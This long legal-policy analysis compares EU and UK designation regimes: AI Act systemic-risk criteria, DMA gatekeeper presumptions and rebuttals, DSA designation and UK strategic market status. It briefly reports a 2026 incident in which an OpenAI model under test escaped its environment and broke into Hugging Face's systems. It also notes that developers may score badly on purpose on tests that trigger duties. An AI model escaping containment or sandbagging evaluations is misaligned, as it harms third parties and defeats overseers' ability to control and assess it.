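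The Commission has also paid for research on the other criteria. Its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, assembled a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to develop practical methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the results as six external reports. One examines training compute thresholds, another proposes a framework for categorising general-purpose models, and the study by Röttger and colleagues covers reach. The work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but the reports do not bind the Commission or developers. A metric from one of them would become part of the legal test only if the Commission adopted it in a delegated act.

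Reach shows why such research is necessary. Consider how the presumption at 10,000 registered business users would treat three developers whose models have equal influence on daily life:

| Developer | How the model reaches people | Registered business users | Presumption of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | Direct sales to 12,000 small firms | 12,000 | Yes |
| Juniper | Sales to 40 software companies, whose products have 100 million users | 40 | No, if only direct customers count |
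| Larch | Free download, which millions of people and firms use on their own machines | None | No |

Hazel meets the presumption because of how it sells its model. Juniper's model could do far more damage if it failed, since a single fault would affect 40 products at once. Larch may not know who uses its model. The Commission can still consider Juniper's and Larch's wider reach, but it would have to gather the evidence itself. It might ask the 40 software companies that use Juniper's model for their user numbers. For Larch, downloads are only a rough guide, because one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and serve it to a million customers.

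Benchmarks come closer than computation to measuring the high-impact capabilities the Act is concerned with, but a fixed pass mark goes out of date just as a fixed number of operations does. If the Commission presumed high-impact capabilities at a score of 80% on some test, most new models might pass within a few years. A relative rule, such as a score within ten points of the best model, would follow the frontier until the best models all scored close to 100%. It would then no longer separate them from the rest, and the Commission would have to replace the test. Developers usually try to do well on benchmarks, but they have a reason to do badly on a test that triggers extra duties, so an authority that relied on scores would need to run at least some of the tests itself.

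The Commission seems to be in no hurry to settle these questions. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, in favour of matters such as procedural rules for general-purpose models. The document concerned the Commission's plans for 2026 and did not reduce its powers, so officials can still designate a model under Annex XIII as it stands. But they would have to apply seven unweighted criteria with little guidance on how to measure several of them, and a developer that challenged the decision in court would point this out.

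The Commission's priorities are understandable because it needed procedural rules before it could impose a fine, and the companies involved in the summer's incidents were already in the class. Better criteria would bring in less well-known developers.

### Models that never leave the company

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model trained with far more than 10^25 operations if its developer uses it only internally, for instance to write code or do research. The question became urgent in 2026 because several incidents that year involved models being tested. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

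On the narrower reading, which Huxiu sets out, the stricter duties apply only to models "placed on the market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act defines a provider, the developer who owes the duties, as someone who places a model on the market, and it defines placing on the market as making the model available in the EU for the first time. An internal research model falls outside all three definitions, so its developer would owe none of the duties on testing, security or incident reports. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the incidents during testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

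The European Commission's materials support a broader reading, at least for models on their way to release. The Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are "developing" one of the most advanced models. Under its guidelines, the duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition, which can happen during training, as it did for Elm. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, likewise wrote that the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release.

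The early notification is weaker evidence than it seems that the other duties begin before release, because a legislature might want advance warning of a model without intending those duties to begin until customers can use it. The purpose of the duties is a better argument. A developer must protect a systemic-risk model from theft, and a thief can copy the model the day training ends, months before its release. If the security duty began only at release, the model would be unprotected for much of the time when it was most valuable to steal.

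Advocates of the broader reading can also point to Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research and testing before release, but not testing "in real world conditions". They can argue that a model that breaks into another company's computers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines testing in real world conditions as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a court might not extend this description of a planned trial to an accident.

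Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act. OpenAI would have had less reason to do so if it had been confident that the Act did not apply. But it may just have been cautious, and a company can report an incident without conceding that the law required it to.

The hardest case is a model that its developer never intends to release. Under Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, the obligations should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the obligations do cover some internal uses. A model that checks every answer a public chatbot gives would probably be essential to the chatbot. One that only helps staff design experiments probably would not be, although this is less clear if the experiments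 produce the company's next commercial model.

The readings lead to different results for the same model, depending on what its developer does with it:

| What the developer does with the model | Narrower reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to it in the EU | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Trains it for release in the EU | Duties wait for release, apart perhaps from notification | Duties apply once it passes the threshold |
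| Uses it internally to run a service for EU customers | Duties probably apply, under Recital 97 | Duties apply |
| Uses it only for its own research | No duties | Duties arguably apply |

The broader reading seems better for models on their way to the market, because it gives the duties to notify and to secure the model a sensible purpose. For a pure research model, the text more clearly supports the narrower reading, even though such a model may be more dangerous. It may be the company's most capable model, and engineers may have removed its safeguards to test it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and only if someone brings a case.

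The answer also affects models that are on sale, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced general-purpose models. If an internal research model does not count as a general-purpose model, the Commission should compare Elm's model only with models that developers have released or are preparing to release. If it does count, Elm could argue that its own model is further behind the frontier than public information suggests. Elm would struggle to prove this, because the evidence would be in its competitors' data centres and perhaps in their confidential notifications to the Commission.

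## Numerical presumptions and how firms rebut them: gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The AI Act's test for a developer's objection comes almost word for word from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and companies have been arguing with the Commission in public under that law since 2023. The DMA deals with the market power of companies that own services such as app stores, search engines and social networks. Other businesses often have to go through these services to reach customers online, and the owners can impose unfair terms or favour their own products. Competition law covers some of this conduct, but only after the event and after a long investigation of each case. The DMA instead sets duties in advance for the companies the Commission names.

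### Three requirements and the numbers attached to them

Article 3(1) lists three requirements, and the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper only if it meets all of them. None of the three is a number. Article 3(2) therefore attaches a rebuttable presumption to each, as the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two courts, explained in its judgment on TikTok's owner, ByteDance:

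| Requirement in Article 3(1) | When Article 3(2) presumes it |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | In the last financial year, at least 45 million end users in the EU were active on the service each month, and at least 10,000 EU businesses used it over the year |
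| It has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one soon | The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A core platform service is one of the ten kinds of service the DMA covers, such as web browsers, social networks and operating systems. A company has to meet only one of the two financial tests, because high turnover in the EU shows that it already makes money from its users there, while a high market value suggests that it soon could.

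Any user count depends on what the Commission treats as one service. Apple has separate app stores for its phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions, and it argued that only the iPhone store reached the thresholds. The General Court disagreed in July 2026, holding that the stores are a single service because they all have the same purpose, to connect app developers with users (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23*, 2026). If Apple had won, other companies could have tried to stay below 45 million users by dividing a large service into several small ones.

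### From notification to duties

A company that reaches all the thresholds must notify the Commission. If it wants to rebut a presumption, Article 3(5) requires it to put its arguments in the notification. It must identify the requirement it disputes and show that, "exceptionally", it does not meet that requirement because of the circumstances in which the service operates. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide.

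Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a lawyer's account of the ByteDance litigation, distinguishes three outcomes for a company's rebuttal. The Commission can accept the rebuttal at once and leave the service off the list. It can reject the rebuttal in the same decision that designates the company. Or, if the arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumption, it can open a market investigation to test them. The law sets a five-month target for this investigation. Once the Commission has listed a service, the company has six months to comply with the main obligations.

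A rebuttal can delay a firm's duties even if it fails, provided the Commission investigates. ByteDance and Microsoft both notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated the firm on 5 September, so its duties for TikTok began in March 2024. The Commission investigated Microsoft's browser, Edge, from 5 September until 12 February 2024. Microsoft won, but if it had lost, its duties for Edge would have begun in August 2024, five months later than ByteDance's.

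Under the DMA, unlike under the AI Act, an objection strong enough to start an investigation delays the duties, even if it eventually fails. The DMA needs no rule at this stage on whether an objection suspends the duties, because they have not yet begun.

A lawsuit does not delay a gatekeeper's duties unless a court orders a delay. ByteDance asked the General Court for interim measures, but the court refused on 9 February 2024, a few weeks before the duties began.

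Under Article 4, the Commission can reconsider a designation at any time, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed substantially or the original information was wrong. The Commission also reviews each designation every three years, and the company remains bound during that review.

### Which arguments have worked

In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers: Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It listed 22 of their services, including Google Search, Apple's App Store, Windows and TikTok. Booking.com followed in May 2024. Twelve other services reached the thresholds but stayed off the list because the Commission accepted their owners' arguments:

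| Service | When and how the Commission decided | Main argument that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook.com | September 2023, at once | Email runs on open standards, so a business can reach these users from any email provider |
| Samsung's browser | September 2023, at once | Low use compared with other browsers, and an engine that Samsung does not control |
| Apple's iMessage | February 2024, after investigation | Low use compared with other messaging services, especially by businesses |
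| Microsoft's Bing | February 2024, after investigation | Very low use compared with Google Search |
| Microsoft Edge | February 2024, after investigation | Low use compared with other browsers, an engine that Microsoft does not control, and too little help from Windows |
| Microsoft Advertising | February 2024, after investigation | Small scale compared with other advertising services |
| X Ads and TikTok Ads | May 2024, at once | Not important gateways for businesses |
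| The social network X | October 2024, after investigation | Not an important gateway for businesses |
| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | February 2026, at once | Small scale and low use |

All of these rebuttals succeeded on the second requirement, that the service is an important gateway, and most of the winning arguments were about relative size. A service can have 45 million users and still be unimportant to businesses if its rivals are many times larger, which a fixed threshold does not measure. The other two requirements are harder to dispute, because a company worth €75 billion has obvious weight in the EU market and a service that has kept 45 million users for three years looks durable.

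As Wolters Kluwer points out, every service that the Commission investigated after a rebuttal avoided designation. The Commission may be lenient once it investigates, or it may equally open an investigation only when the company has already made a strong case, which would also lead to a high success rate. With only five services, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The Edge case has the most detailed public reasoning because a competitor challenged the outcome. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) reports that Edge accounted for 5.8% of web pages viewed in Europe in December 2022, compared with 59% for Google's Chrome and 22% for Apple's Safari. The Commission accepted that Edge had a high number of users but gave more weight to its much smaller scale.

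Microsoft also pointed out that Edge does not have its own browser engine, the software that turns a website's code into a page. Edge uses Blink, which the Chromium project manages. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but a project administrator must approve them. The Commission concluded that Microsoft could not freely decide how websites appear in its own browser, which made it less of a gatekeeper.

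Windows was the weakest part of Microsoft's case, because Microsoft installs Edge on Windows computers, pins it to the taskbar and shows a discouraging message to people who use it to download a rival browser. The Commission decided these advantages had too little effect, since Windows users still used Chrome far more. It also asked companies how much Edge mattered to them, and fewer than a third called it important or crucial.

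The Norwegian browser company Opera sued. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to offer its users a choice of browsers, probably including Opera's. According to *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026), Opera argued that Edge is a chokepoint because the owner of a new Windows computer has to use it to download anything else. The General Court accepted that people use Edge this way, but noted that Chrome and Firefox had overcome this obstacle. It dismissed the whole case in September 2026. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) confirms that the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage and compare it with that of other browsers.

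Opera's argument on this last point was stronger than the result suggests. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should disregard economic arguments about market definition, and Opera said that a comparison with Chrome and Safari was market-share analysis under another name. The court replied that the Commission had not defined a market, because it had not decided which products compete with each other or in what area. But the choice of comparison still had a large effect. On Windows computers alone, Edge had a substantial share of the time people spent in browsers, at 20% to 30%, compared with 50% to 60% for Chrome. The court rejected this narrower comparison because the DMA has a single category for web browsers on all devices. The statute's list of services therefore determined which products were compared, as market definition does in a competition case.

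For designation generally, the court's ruling that Opera could sue may matter more than the rest of the judgment. The court found that the Commission's decision affected Opera directly and individually, although the Commission had argued that Opera took little part in the investigation. A competitor with something to gain can therefore go to court when a firm may have been wrongly left out. This check depends on competitors knowing about the decision, so it would be much weaker under the AI Act, where an accepted objection can stay secret.

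### A service that left the list

In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider its designation of Facebook Marketplace, where people and businesses advertise goods for sale. The Commission removed the service from the list in April 2025 (a date also given in Lawful Legal's *When Designation Meets Due Process*) because its number of business users had fallen below the threshold.

Meta had meanwhile challenged the original designation. In June 2026 the General Court annulled it for Marketplace, because the Commission had not adequately explained its reasoning, but upheld it for Messenger. RTÉ called the Marketplace ruling largely academic. It came too late to spare Meta the duties, which had applied for about 13 months before the Commission withdrew the designation. Lawful Legal concludes that Marketplace was never lawfully a gatekeeper service. That may be right, but the court faulted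 only the Commission's explanation and did not find that Marketplace was unimportant to businesses.

### ByteDance's rebuttal

ByteDance's case is the clearest example of a failed rebuttal. Its market value was above €75 billion, and TikTok was available in every member state. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, and had exceeded the thresholds for both end users and business users in each of the previous three years. ByteDance originally disputed the three-year figure and argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, not a social network. In court it dropped both points and focused on arguing that TikTok was an exception.

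On the first requirement, ByteDance argued that it had little impact on the EU market, because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in all three years and most of its market value came from its business in China. The Commission dismissed the turnover figure as irrelevant, since ByteDance had met the alternative test on market value. The General Court held that this was a legal error, because low turnover can support a wider argument that a company has few prospects of making money from its European users. But low turnover cannot defeat the presumption by itself, since a company would then have to meet both financial tests for the presumption to hold.

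The error did not help ByteDance, because the rest of that wider argument failed. The General Court pointed out that a company can spend money from China on expanding in Europe. ByteDance said its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU, but it had to prove that these barriers would stop it from using its wealth there. TikTok's rapid growth suggested that they had not stopped it.

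ByteDance gave several arguments that TikTok was not an important gateway. One was that TikTok lacked an ecosystem, a set of connected services like Meta's or Google's that makes it harder for users to leave. The General Court agreed that an ecosystem can be relevant, but held that a single service can be an important gateway without one. The Commission had found that TikTok reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram without an ecosystem as large as Meta's.

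ByteDance also argued that TikTok's users were not locked in, because many of them multi-homed, meaning that they used competing services such as Facebook or Instagram as well. The General Court considered this normal for social networks. Facebook and Instagram were already popular when TikTok arrived in 2018, so many of TikTok's new users could be expected to keep their old accounts. The Commission had also found that people spent significantly more time on TikTok than on other social networks.

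ByteDance compared TikTok with Facebook and Instagram, much as Microsoft successfully compared Edge with Chrome. But the gap was smaller for TikTok, which was half the size of its largest rivals and growing, whereas Edge had about a tenth of Chrome's page views. No court has ruled where between a tenth and a half a service becomes an important gateway, so a company in that range would struggle to predict the outcome.

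On the third requirement, ByteDance described itself as a challenger whose position was not yet entrenched, and noted that competitors had copied its short videos. The General Court held that TikTok had strengthened its position despite this competition.

### How much proof, and of what kind

The General Court also settled, at least for now, how strong a rebuttal has to be. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough, because a market investigation could then resolve them. Citing the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5), the court required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question. A company does not, however, need to disprove the presumption conclusively.

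The court was more generous about what evidence a company may use. The DMA's preamble directs the Commission to consider only matters that relate directly to the numerical criteria, such as how far a service exceeds the thresholds. ByteDance feared that this would exclude non-numerical evidence, but the court held that such evidence is admissible if it relates directly to one of the presumptions. The examples in the preamble are not a complete list. The only example for the third requirement is how many years a service has met the thresholds, which is almost the same as the presumption itself, so a company that could rely on nothing else could never rebut it.

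Two kinds of argument remain inadmissible: economic arguments about how to define the market, and claims that the company's conduct is efficient.

The General Court held that a company cannot present rebuttal evidence in court that it did not first give to the Commission. At the later appeal hearing, ByteDance cited evidence that it had only 8% to 12% of the market, but the General Court had already found that evidence inadmissible. A company therefore has to anticipate, in one document, almost every reason the Commission might give for rejecting its case.

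ByteDance complained that it had not had a fair chance to make its case. It held four meetings with the Commission before notifying. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. The final decision found that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, because it owned popular video-editing software and other applications, but the Commission had not put this finding to ByteDance beforehand. The General Court acknowledged the omission but decided that the Commission's other reasons were enough to reject ByteDance's arguments. This result is uncomfortable for a company that can offer evidence only once, though ByteDance's main difficulty was that its arguments were weak on facts it already knew.

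### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reported that the appeal was heard on 12 May 2026 by the Grand Chamber, a panel of judges for important cases, and was the first gatekeeper case to get that far. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance's lawyers argued that the law was meant for entrenched companies but was being applied to fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable, and that TikTok's growth was a reason to act.

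The Commission's reading of the third requirement is better, because the requirement expressly includes a company that will foreseeably have a durable position in the near future. But this does not settle how much proof ByteDance needed to get an investigation. Its lawyers argued that a company should first have to rebut only the presumption, with evidence that need not be conclusive, and should make its full case against designation during the investigation. The Wolters Kluwer article describes this two-stage approach as sensible, since a company can hardly know all the evidence it will need when it notifies the Commission. It also expresses doubt that different wording would make rebuttal much easier.

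If raising doubts were enough to rebut the presumption, ByteDance would have had a much better chance of an investigation in 2023, and with it five more months without duties. Most large companies can find an economist to raise doubts about their importance, so a low standard would bring back the long company-by-company investigations that the presumptions were meant to avoid.

Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed dismissing the appeal in his opinion of 15 October 2026. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi keeps the requirement of a high degree of plausibility, although he calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. Biondi says the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also agrees that a company must put all its rebuttal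 material in the notification.

Article 3(5) says the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company presents strong enough arguments, and the Commission told the court that this left it a choice. Biondi thinks the Commission cannot reject such arguments without investigating, though it could presumably still accept them at once, as it did with Gmail. A company that meets the high standard would therefore have a right to an investigation before being rejected, which is valuable given how past investigations have ended.

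Schrepel compares the procedure with Article 102, the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant market position. Under Article 102, the authority has the burden of proof, and the company can bring new evidence to the General Court. Under the DMA, the company has the burden of proof and must present its evidence at the start. Schrepel thinks this difference is part of the law's design and not a mistake by Biondi, but he objects that the DMA borrows ideas from competition law without its safeguards. His objection has some force for accusations, since a finding of abuse means that a company has broken the law, whereas a designation does not. Designation is still costly, however, and a wrongly designated company needs a realistic way to prove the error.

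An opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, and Biondi addressed only some of ByteDance's arguments, as the court had asked. The court had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026. By then, TikTok had been under the gatekeeper duties for two years and nine months.

### Designating by a single user count

The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, deals with the risks that large online services pose to the public, such as the spread of illegal content. Its test is much simpler. The Commission designates any online platform or search engine that reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes as 10% of the EU's population. The test does not consider turnover, market value or the number of business users.

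The DSA also has no counterpart to Article 3(5) of the DMA, so a company cannot argue that its service is unimportant or harmless despite having 45 million users. Microsoft's rebuttal for Edge would not work here. A company can still dispute the count. The German fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that the Commission should have counted only customers who saw goods from outside sellers, and lost in September 2025. The heavier duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation. The Commission ends the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year.

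Even this rule can take a long time to apply if the service is new. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) observed that the number was clear, but it was uncertain whether ChatGPT was a search engine, since it writes an answer where a traditional search engine returns a list of links. The paper argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and classify it as a search engine.

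The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, ten months after the disclosure. By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules* (2026). The Commission also designated the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox that day. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service on the list, which then had 28 entries.

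PPC Land puts the compliance deadline at the end of December 2026, while Pinsent Masons puts it in January 2027. Under either deadline, OpenAI will have to meet the duties for ChatGPT as a service, whichever of its models the service uses. Whether those models belong in the AI Act's systemic-risk class is a separate question, and it cannot be answered from the number of people who use ChatGPT.

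## Designating firms that miss the numbers

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million users in the EU according to figures Apple gave in July 2023, so the DMA's presumption did not apply to it. The Commission designated it anyway in April 2024, after investigating how far businesses and users depended on it. Annex XIII gives the Commission a comparable power over AI models. Authorities have completed several investigations like the iPadOS one under the DMA and a similar UK law.

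### The DMA's qualitative route

Article 3(8) requires the Commission to designate a company that meets the three requirements in Article 3(1), even if it misses some of the thresholds for presuming that it does. The requirements are the same as for any other gatekeeper, but the Commission has to establish through a market investigation under Article 17 that the company meets them.

The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish version of its official summary of the iPadOS decision, lists seven factors the Commission may consider. They are the company's size; its numbers of business users and end users; network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join) and advantages from access to data; economies of scale and scope; lock-in, including the difficulty of switching; a conglomerate or vertically integrated structure;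 and any other structural characteristic of the business. The Commission may rely on some or all of them, and none has a set weight.

Annex XIII also lists seven unweighted criteria, but they inform a single overall judgement about whether a model is equivalent to the most capable ones. The DMA's factors are evidence for three separate requirements. A company avoids designation if it defeats the Commission on any one requirement, so its lawyers have more specific issues to contest.

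The burden of proof also shifts to the Commission when a company is below the thresholds, because there is no presumption to rebut. A company above the thresholds keeps the burden even if the Commission opens an investigation. According to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, the Commission designates such a company if the company "was not able to demonstrate" that it falls outside the requirements.

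The Commission must "endeavour" to finish its investigation within 12 months and to send the company its preliminary findings within six. Missing either target has no automatic consequence. A committee of member states gives a non-binding opinion on the draft decision under the advisory procedure. If the company does not yet have a durable position but foreseeably will, Article 17(4) allows the Commission to impose only some of the duties.

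### iPadOS

Apple might have come under the duties for iPadOS without a separate investigation. On 25 July 2023 the European Commission sent Apple a preliminary view that listed iPadOS together with iOS, Apple's phone operating system. If the two had counted as one service, the number of iPhone users would have put that service over the threshold. By September the Commission had concluded that they were separate services, and it opened an investigation into iPadOS on the day it designated iOS.

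The European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), the decision opening that investigation, explains that iPadOS had more than enough business users but too few end users. Apple easily passed the financial tests, so the dispute concerned the other two requirements, that iPadOS be an important gateway and that its position be durable.

In *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission reported that iPadOS had roughly 110,000 business users, eleven times the threshold. Its end users fell short of the 45 million threshold but were close to it and likely to rise in number. The high number of business users could not make up for this shortfall under the numerical test, but the Commission could consider both figures together in a qualitative assessment.

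The Commission also found that Apple's customers and app developers were locked in. Customers who switched would lose the connections between their tablets, phones and computers, and developers could not easily give up iPad owners, who are unusually willing to pay for apps. The iPad was especially important for some products, such as games. To show that Apple's position was durable, the Commission relied on iPadOS having been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for more than ten years.

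Apple received the preliminary findings on 13 December 2023, examined the Commission's file, and replied five weeks later, on 17 January 2024. ByteDance had answered the Commission's preliminary views on TikTok within one week. The Commission decided Apple's case on 29 April, just under eight months after opening it.

The duties began six months later, at the end of October 2024. Among other things, Apple had to allow alternative app stores on the iPad and let users choose their default browser (European Commission, *Apple's operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations*, 2024). The same duties had applied to the iPhone since March.

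Waiting for iPadOS to meet the user threshold would have taken much longer. If it had first reached 45 million users in 2024, the presumption of a durable position, which takes three years, would not have applied until the end of 2026. Apple would then have had two months to notify the Commission, the Commission 45 working days to decide, and Apple six months to comply. The duties would have begun in about November 2027, three years later than they did.

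### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The iPad narrowly missed one threshold. Cloud computing is a harder test of the qualitative route because the DMA's way of counting users suits it badly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent computing power to other businesses to run their websites and apps. The Act's annex counts people as end users only if they use the cloud service itself in return for some kind of payment. Someone watching a film from a streaming company that rents Amazon's servers would probably not count, even though the film depends on those servers.

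The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. On 25 June 2026, about a month past its six-month target, it took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers despite missing the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, and they seemed to have outpaced competitors in capacity and investment. Their customers also faced high switching costs. To show a significant impact on the EU market, the Commission could point to both companies' existing status as gatekeepers for other services.

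The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems. These findings support designating the companies as cloud providers, but they do not make the companies' AI models gatekeeper services.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 October that the Commission had drafted decisions to designate both services and planned to adopt them in November, though the date could slip. If the Commission adopts them that month, the duties would apply from May 2027. Amazon has argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that further rules could discourage investment. This is an objection to more duties, and it does little to show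 that AWS is not an important gateway.

A better objection is that the Commission started to designate the companies before it knew whether the DMA's obligations would suit them. On the same day in November 2025, it opened a third investigation, into whether those obligations can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing. The legislature wrote many of the obligations with app stores and social networks in mind. Designation nevertheless imposes all of them, except on companies whose position is not yet durable, which face a lighter version.

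The official 12 months also exclude the time before a case opens. In spring 2024, Pinsent Masons' *European Commission makes first 'qualitative' designation under Digital Markets Act* reported that remarks by a Commission official suggested cloud providers might be next, possibly by this route. The Commission opened the investigations about a year and a half later. Three or more member states can jointly ask the Commission to investigate a company. It then has four months to consider whether there are reasonable grounds, but it does not have to investigate.

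### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity only after an investigation. The company must have a worldwide turnover above £25 billion or a UK turnover above £1 billion. Exceeding either threshold makes a company eligible for investigation but creates no presumption that it has strategic market status.

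The CMA must then find that the company has both substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and a position of strategic significance. To judge market power, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead. A company has a position of strategic significance if it meets any of four conditions: it is very large in the activity, many other businesses use the activity in their own work, it could extend its power into other activities, or it can strongly influence how other businesses behave.

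By law, the CMA must finish an investigation within nine months, which it can extend by up to three for special reasons. It must consult the public on its proposed decision. A designation lapses after five years unless the CMA investigates again and renews it, so the CMA has to justify keeping a company on the list. Under the DMA, a company stays listed unless the Commission removes it.

The CMA opened its first case, on Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, three days before the deadline. Google handled more than 90% of general searches in the UK, and over 200,000 businesses there used its search advertising. The CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October, the last day allowed, after investigations that began on 23 January. It treated each company's operating system, app store and browser as parts of one platform.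 The DMA puts them in separate categories and requires a decision on each, so iPadOS needed its own investigation.

An authority that is free to define the activity has the difficult task of deciding where it ends. For Google, the hardest part was deciding which AI products to include. The CMA included AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, and AI Mode, which lets users ask the search engine questions in a conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant, a separate product that people also use for tasks such as writing and coding, but promised to keep that choice under review.

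The boundary has practical effects. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, a feature inside the designated activity. Yet people can look up a fact in either AI Mode or Gemini, and Google could move features from one to the other. The CMA's line was reasonable for the products of 2025, but the designation lasts five years, long enough for those products to change several times. The Act allows a new investigation before the five years are over.

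The CMA also considered whether AI assistants such as ChatGPT were about to take Google's users, in which case its market power would not be entrenched. It concluded that they were unlikely to remove that power within five years. A count of current users could not have answered this question, but the CMA's answer is a forecast about a fast-changing market, and Google had to accept a designation based on it.

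In the UK, a designated company's main duties come from separate conduct requirements, which the CMA has to design for each company and consult on. This avoids applying app-store rules to cloud services, but it takes longer. The CMA published its first proposed requirements for Google's search business more than three months after the designation.

### The price of an investigation

The numerical route is much faster. Apple notified its advertising and maps services on 27 November 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) records a decision on 5 February, ten weeks later. The qualitative cases took several times as long:

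| Case | Investigation opened | Decision | Time to decision | When the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPadOS (EU) | 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | Just under 8 months | Six months after the decision |
| AWS and Azure (EU) | 18 November 2025 | Planned for November 2026 | About 12 months, if on time | Six months after the decision |
| Google search (UK) | 14 January 2025 | 10 October 2025 | Just under 9 months | When the CMA imposes each requirement |
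| Apple's and Google's mobile platforms (UK) | 23 January 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 9 months | When the CMA imposes each requirement |

Some of this time goes into gathering better evidence. In the cloud cases, the Commission questioned customers and competitors and worked with the Dutch competition authority, and Amazon and Microsoft could examine its file before replying. These steps provide safeguards against wrongly designating a firm that a user count does not. They also take staff time, which may be one reason the Commission has opened so few of these cases.

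The loss of predictability is harder to measure. A company can tell when it is nearing 45 million users, but it cannot calculate how an official will judge seven unweighted factors. The surprise has been limited so far because Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services and had compliance departments. A company facing its first designation would have more reason to complain. The UK's turnover floor gives smaller firms certainty, but it also puts a company like Cedar, which has a dangerous model and little revenue, beyond the authority's reach.

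Every completed investigation in the table ended in designation, the opposite of the EU's record after rebuttals. If authorities open a case only when they already expect a particular result, choosing whom to investigate matters more than the investigation itself, and that choice is the step with the fewest rules.

How much the delay matters depends on how long the firm's position lasts. iPadOS had been a leading tablet system for a decade, so the almost 14 months between the opening of the case and the first duties did users relatively little harm. If the largest AI training runs quadruple in size every year, they grow about fivefold in the same period. After an investigation of that length, the Commission could designate a developer for a model the developer had already replaced. The AI Act has no six-month wait after the decision, but the Commission would still need time to gather the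 evidence.

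## Ranking firms against each other: the list of global systemically important banks

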